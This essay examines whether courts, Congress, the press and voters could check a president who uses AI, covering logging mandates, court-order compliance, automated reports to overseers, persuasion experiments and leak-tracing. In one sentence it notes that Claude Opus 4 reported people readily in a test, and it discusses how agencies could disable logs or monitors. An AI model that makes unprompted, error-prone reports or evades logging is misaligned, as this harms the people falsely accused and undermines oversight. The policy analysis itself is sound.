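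Courts can be just as slow today. On 25 June 2026 a federal judge ordered the Justice Department to start reviewing foreign-language documents in its files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Four months later, an appeals court was still considering the department's request for a delay, which it refused (IBTimes UK, *Federal Appeals Court Rejects Trump DOJ's Bid to Halt Epstein Files Review*, 2026).

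The Lawfare scholars fear that AI systems could act so fast, and in so many places at once, that courts could not stop them in time. The people harmed would have to seek a remedy afterwards, which is especially difficult when the federal government is responsible. This is a forecast, but officials have often acted before courts could stop them, even without AI. Nixon had Cox fired in one evening, and Gesell ruled on the firing 25 days later.

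The bigger change would be in scale. An automated system could open a tax audit of every donor on a list in the time Bork needed to sign one letter. A judge can issue an emergency order within hours, but only after someone discovers the harm and sues.

Late rulings matter less when a court can reverse what the government did.

| Government action | What a court could do afterwards |
|---|---|
| Firing an official | Order reinstatement, though a successor may have the job |
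| Auditing political opponents | Stop the audits, but not erase what officials learned |
| Cutting off benefits | Order repayment, but not undo an eviction |
| Deporting someone | Order officials to seek the person's return, which may depend on another country |
| Leaking private files | Forbid further use, but not recover every copy |
| Deleting the only copy of a record | Punish those responsible |
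| Killing someone | Award damages to the family, if the law allows it |

The law can make officials wait before they do something irreversible. For example, the 1978 act requires that Congress get 60 days' notice before a president destroys records of interest to it. A similar pause before irreversible automated actions would give people time to sue, though it would need exceptions for emergencies. It would also need enforcement, since Trump ignored the 30-day notice rule when he fired inspectors general in 2025.

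### Mandatory logs

Forethought wants Congress to require comprehensive logs of the government's use of AI and designate them as federal records, so that agencies could no longer decide case by case whether to keep a prompt. DiNapoli suggests that Congress fund the president's own model only if the system saves its prompts, outputs and logs. That condition may be easier to defend in court than the 1978 act, because even the Office of Legal Counsel accepts that Congress may use funding to encourage results, though not to regulate another branch directly.

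A president could order an agency's technical staff to switch off the logging, based on a new legal opinion. The Archivist could do little to stop him. When someone unlawfully removes federal records and the agency's head does nothing, the Archivist can only ask the attorney general to act or tell Congress. The president can also fire the Archivist, as Trump did in 2025.

Keeping a second copy outside the executive branch would make the logs harder to destroy, but a law requiring this would be easier to challenge in court, since Brennan upheld the 1974 act partly because the executive branch kept control of Nixon's papers. Comprehensive logs would also give a president a powerful way to monitor his own employees, so any law requiring them should limit who can search them.

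### AI that obeys court orders

The Lawfare scholars ask whether developers could build government AI to comply with court orders automatically. A court might send a verified order that made every AI agent stop the forbidden action at once. This would help only after a judge had ruled, and it would help most when officials would otherwise ignore the order or carry it out slowly, as judges have accused immigration officials of doing.

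Court orders can also be vague. An AI agent told to "facilitate" Kilmar Abrego Garcia's return from El Salvador would have had to work out what that word required. AI agents would also need a reliable way to reject forged orders, or an intruder could use one to shut down lawful work.

Whoever runs the system could remove the rule, retrain the model or give the work to a different model. Courts enforce their orders by threatening people with fines or jail, and neither threat works on a machine. Bates could protect most White House records without ordering Trump to do anything, because a court can bind Trump's aides. If AI replaced those aides, the law would have to make a named official answerable for each system.

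### Automatic reports to overseers

An AI system could also report suspicious behaviour to someone outside the agency that uses it. Forethought suggests congressional committees or the court that approves intelligence surveillance. The Lawfare scholars ask whether systems could send committees updates in real time. Such reports might partly replace sources like Mark Felt, who could go to a reporter, but they would go only to the recipients the designers chose.

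False alarms would be a serious problem. A government system that reported people as readily as Claude Opus 4 did in Anthropic's test could accuse innocent officials or reveal secrets. Sending reports only to people cleared to read them would reduce the risk of leaks, but overseers would still have to check the accusations.

The agency running the system could disable its reports or make it less sensitive. A president could also claim that reports about his own office violate executive privilege. The Office of Legal Counsel has concluded that Congress could not give the president's executive office an inspector general, and it might object to automatic reports for similar reasons.

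Some recipients are also easier to silence than others. A president can fire an inspector general, and a committee chairman from the president's party can leave the reports unread. The president cannot fire federal judges, but they would see only what the system sent them. Forethought also wants the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, to have more capacity to audit AI used in national security. The president cannot order its auditors to stop, but he can tell his agencies to deny them access to the systems.

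## Could Congress, the press and voters still respond?

Even a complete log of a president's use of AI would not stop him unless someone acted on it. In 1973, reporters and televised hearings showed voters the evidence, and Congress acted on it. AI could help a president respond to a scandal, find the people who leaked it and act faster than a committee can investigate. These are mostly predictions, but researchers have measured how much AI can change political opinions in experiments with tens of thousands of people.

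### A White House that answers every voter

In Rozenshtein's scenario, set in 2027, Congress is investigating a presidential scandal, courts have ruled against the president, and the White House switches on a "Presidential AI Response System". A parent in suburban Ohio who worries about safety sees fake local crime statistics and posts claiming that the investigation threatens police funding. Her neighbour, a law student who cares about civil liberties, sees posts calling the investigation a partisan witch hunt. The system tests its messages on different groups and rewrites them based on the results. The White House also persuades social media companies to show fewer posts about the hearings, and it publishes so much that it drowns out its opponents.

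Rozenshtein's nearest real example is GoLaxy, a Chinese company. According to leaked documents he cites, its software monitors millions of posts a day and writes personalised replies, and the Chinese government has used it against protesters in Hong Kong and to influence elections in Taiwan.

Rozenshtein's legal argument rests on the government speech doctrine. The Supreme Court has held that the First Amendment limits what the government may do about other people's speech, but not what it says itself. A city can therefore choose which monuments to put in its park. He argues that nothing in the cases limits how much the government may say or how precisely it may aim its messages.

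He is probably right about the messages, but he goes too far in concluding that the First Amendment would not restrain the system at all. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech. That would cover threats to a social media company, though not a polite request. Congress has also long used spending laws to bar agencies from paying for "publicity or propaganda" it has not authorised. Its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), applies this rule to messages that hide their official source, and in 2015 found that the Environmental Protection Agency had broken it in a social media campaign. The GAO can't prosecute anyone, so the rule has little force unless Congress cares about it.

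### How well AI persuades

Experiments have found little evidence that personalisation, the most alarming part of the scenario, makes AI much more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 AI models argue with almost 77,000 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. Giving the models information about each participant increased the shift in agreement by only 0.43 points on average. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages on American issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

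In the British experiments, a conversation was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by AI. That weakens Rozenshtein's scenario, which relies mostly on posts that people scroll past. But Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from interaction, so the evidence is mixed.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. The study recruited 6,923 people in Britain for text conversations, most of them about one of ten policy questions. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and prepared for about eight paid hours. They moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and AI moved it 4.6 points further. AI also moved opinion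 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

AI lost this advantage when the researchers limited it to messages of about 50 words at human typing speed. Under those limits it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, which suggests that its advantage came from supplying more information. Inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart. The fake crime statistics in Rozenshtein's scenario might therefore work quite well on people who engaged with them.

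### Would it work on committed partisans?

People's views of a president are harder to change than their views on a policy. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment in which more than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. Support for the candidate the model backed rose by only two or three points out of 100. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes with the model that supported her, roughly four times the effect of an average political advertisement. The effect was at least ten points in another test, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, an issue on which few voters can have had lifelong loyalties.

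The effects also faded.

| What AI tried to change | Effect straight afterwards | Effect later |
|---|---|---|
| British policy views (2025) | 8.3 points with a basic instruction | 36–42% of one model's effect after a month |
| British policy views (2026) | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| Preference for Harris or Trump | 2–3 points | About a third of the effect after a month |
| Charity donations from a £1 bonus | 21 pence more | None detected after about 4.5 months |

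In the third row, about one point or less remained after a month. That could decide a close vote, but it would not save a president whom most of the public wanted removed.

People loyal to one party can still change how they feel about the other. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, a 2026 study, 1,104 Democrats chatted with an AI for five minutes, either about how Republicans think about environmental policy or about cats and dogs. A week later, those who had discussed Republicans still felt slightly warmer towards them, and the effect was strongest among the most extreme partisans.

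Distrust of the source reduces a chatbot's power to persuade more reliably. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had ChatGPT try to correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans. Some had first read that it was biased against their party and seen a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from the other side. They changed their minds 28% less than people who saw no warning, and they argued back more. A chatbot run openly by the White House would meet the same resistance from the president's opponents. His supporters might trust it more, but the experiment did not test a chatbot that seemed to favour the participant's own party.

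A White House that hid its role would avoid this problem, so disclosure rules matter. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a label had little effect, while telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its influence. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning before the conversation gave people some protection.

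A president facing impeachment mainly needs his own voters to stay loyal and to pressure wavering senators, and he may not need to convert anyone. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), talking to AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by an average of 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. AI might help a future president get his supporters to send enough messages to match the angry telegrams of October 1973.

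These experiments paid people to take part, and the conversations in the comparison with human experts lasted a median of 14 minutes. A president can't make voters talk to his chatbot for that long, and his critics can use the same technology. The experiments also tested whether AI could change people's views, not whether it could keep them from changing as damaging evidence came out, which is what a president facing a scandal needs. How far the results apply to a real scandal is therefore uncertain, but they give little reason to think AI could make most voters forget one.

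A president might do better by influencing the chatbots people already use. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies that supply AI models could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A July 2025 executive order already requires AI systems bought by the government to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Forethought thinks those are good requirements, but a president who could decide what counts as neutral might press suppliers to soften what their models say about him.

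### Finding a reporter's source

Mark Felt kept his job because he knew too much for Nixon to fire him. Most sources don't have that protection. In 2017 the National Security Agency traced how a secret report had reached the news site The Intercept. Six people had printed the report. One of them, the contractor Reality Winner, had exchanged emails with the site from her work computer, and she went to prison for the leak.

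That search required only ordinary records and a short list of suspects. AI could make such a search practical even when thousands of people have seen a document. It could check the records of who opened the document against those people's emails, calendars and building entries, and against the wording of the published story. The government manages its email centrally, as Rozenshtein notes, which would make this easier.

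The results would often be wrong. Suppose 10,000 employees had read a document and one of them leaked it. Software that caught the leaker but wrongly flagged 1% of the others would also flag about 100 innocent people. No court should convict anyone on that evidence, but investigators could look closely at about 100 people instead of 10,000. Employees who knew this might stop talking to reporters even if the software rarely worked.

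Reporters' own records are also less safe than they were. In 2025 the Justice Department withdrew a policy that had largely stopped prosecutors from seizing those records in leak investigations. In January 2026 FBI agents searched the home of Hannah Natanson, a Washington Post reporter, and took her phone and computers while investigating a contractor accused of illegally keeping classified material. She had written that more than 1,000 federal employees had contacted her. Neither step required AI, but AI would make sorting the contacts and messages on a seized device much quicker.

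AI also helps reporters. In 2016 an international group of journalists used software to search the Panama Papers, 11.5 million leaked files about companies in tax havens. In 2024 The New York Times used AI to transcribe and search more than 400 hours of recorded meetings of activists who distrusted American elections. A few reporters could now search a collection as large as the one John Doar's staff indexed on cards for the impeachment inquiry. They would still have to check each passage against the original, because AI models sometimes produce false quotations.

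These tools only work on documents that reporters already have. Forethought suggests that watchdog groups systematically request the government's AI purchasing records and usage logs. The scholars writing for Lawfare ask whether AI could give whistleblowers an untraceable way to reach Congress or an inspector general. Such a channel would replace part of what Felt did, but not the judgement that let Woodward trust him. Untraceable accusations are easy to fake, and AI makes it easier to fake them convincingly.

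### The double black box

The term "double black box" comes from Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia. In Rozenshtein's account, the inner box is an AI system that even its designers can't fully explain, and the outer box is official secrecy, which lets the executive branch decide what Congress and the courts may see. A committee that gets past the secrecy may still not understand the AI system.

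Speed makes this worse. In Rozenshtein's hypothetical, a foreign AI system probes the American power grid at 3:47 in the morning. A US military system decides to counterattack within about a second and disrupts the foreign country's military networks within three minutes. An officer learns of it at 3:51, the president over breakfast, and congressional leaders later that day, when CNN reports it.

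The president in this story has also lost control. The important decision came earlier, when someone approved the rules under which the system could attack by itself. Congress could review those rules in advance, without having to keep up with events as fast as a machine does.

Government secrecy may also matter more than the difficulty of understanding how a system works internally. Members of Congress need to know who authorised the system, what instructions it received and what it did, and they can judge this without understanding its internal calculations. Secrecy is harder to overcome because the agency under investigation usually holds the answers. Congress set up permanent intelligence committees after the Church Committee's inquiry in the 1970s, and their members can see classified material, but they still rely heavily on agencies to tell them what exists.

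### Why Congress gains less from AI

The Lawfare scholars describe Congress as "a 'they' not an 'it'". A president can order every agency to adopt one AI system and use it for his purposes. The 535 members of Congress answer to different voters, and many of them want the president to succeed. AI could give each of them better research and faster drafting, but they would still have to agree. The executive branch also has far more daily work that AI can do.

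The executive branch may also get the technology sooner. Forethought reports that a recent executive order gives at least some parts of the government access to frontier AI models up to 30 days before the companies release them to other trusted partners. Congress, meanwhile, has fewer technical advisers of its own than it could have. In 1995 it stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment, which it had created in 1972 to explain new technology to members.

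But Congress can investigate without all its members agreeing. A committee majority can issue subpoenas and hire experts, as the House Judiciary Committee did in 1974. The disadvantage is therefore smaller in oversight than in passing laws, at least when the president's opponents control the committees.

### Money and the defence bill

Congress can refuse a president money more easily than it can pass a new law. Agencies need new spending bills every year, either house can block one by a simple majority, and the president can't veto a refusal. But he can keep spending money that Congress has already approved, and he can blame his opponents if the government shuts down. AI might also weaken Congress's power over spending over time, because a president whose software did the work of thousands of employees would need less money for salaries.

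Forethought recommends putting new rules in the annual bills that authorise defence and intelligence programmes. Congress has to pass these bills, so members can attach provisions that would fail as separate bills. Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, and both houses overrode him within ten days.

Military use of AI is only lightly regulated so far. A Defense Department directive covers autonomous weapons, but Forethought points out that the department could rescind it at any time. Congress has required the defense secretary to report changes to the directive within 30 days and to report each year, until 2029, on the autonomous weapons approved and deployed. These laws keep Congress informed about what the department is doing but forbid very little. Forethought says that general-purpose AI in the military is "not specifically regulated at all", and that democratic oversight of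 surveillance and force is not on track to happen.

Forethought proposes limiting how much autonomous force one person can command, requiring several people to approve the most dangerous uses, and creating technical barriers to using autonomous weapons against domestic opponents. It also wants Congress to close a loophole that lets agencies buy personal data from commercial brokers. It concedes that some rules could slow the armed forces down while foreign rivals go ahead.

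Conditions on purchases could settle part of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. If Congress banned mass surveillance of Americans, the department's standard of "any lawful use" would exclude it, and the limit would come from elected legislators instead of a company. The president's lawyers might still claim that the ban intruded on his powers as commander in chief.

Such a condition would be hard to enforce. The Lawfare scholars ask how Congress could know that a system contains no hidden instructions, or that an agency isn't using it for work Congress never approved. They suggest Congress might have to approve individual systems for particular functions. That would give members more control, but agencies could wait months for permission to replace obsolete software.

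### Does capacity help without the will?

Rozenshtein wants to restore the Office of Technology Assessment and give the Congressional Research Service more AI experts. Forethought proposes fellowships that would place technical specialists in congressional offices. These proposals would help members who already want to investigate, and would cost little compared with what the executive branch spends on AI. The Lawfare scholars also ask whether AI could audit secret systems without revealing sensitive information, which might give auditors access that agencies now deny them.

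Rozenshtein concedes that expertise "doesn't guarantee political will". For example, senators needed no technical advice to understand the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, yet the Senate acquitted Trump. Better software can't make members of Congress vote to impeach or convict a president.

Investigators can still change what members of Congress want by finding evidence the members can't ignore. Committee staff were the first investigators to learn of Nixon's tapes, which eventually turned his own defenders against him. A technical team might have a similar effect if it found, in an agency's logs, an order to audit the president's opponents.

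Giving the GAO more capacity is probably the proposal that best protects against a Congress reluctant to investigate. The GAO's head serves a single 15-year term, and the agency takes requests from committees' senior minority members as well as their chairmen. It could therefore keep examining the government's AI under a majority loyal to the president, unless that majority cut its budget.
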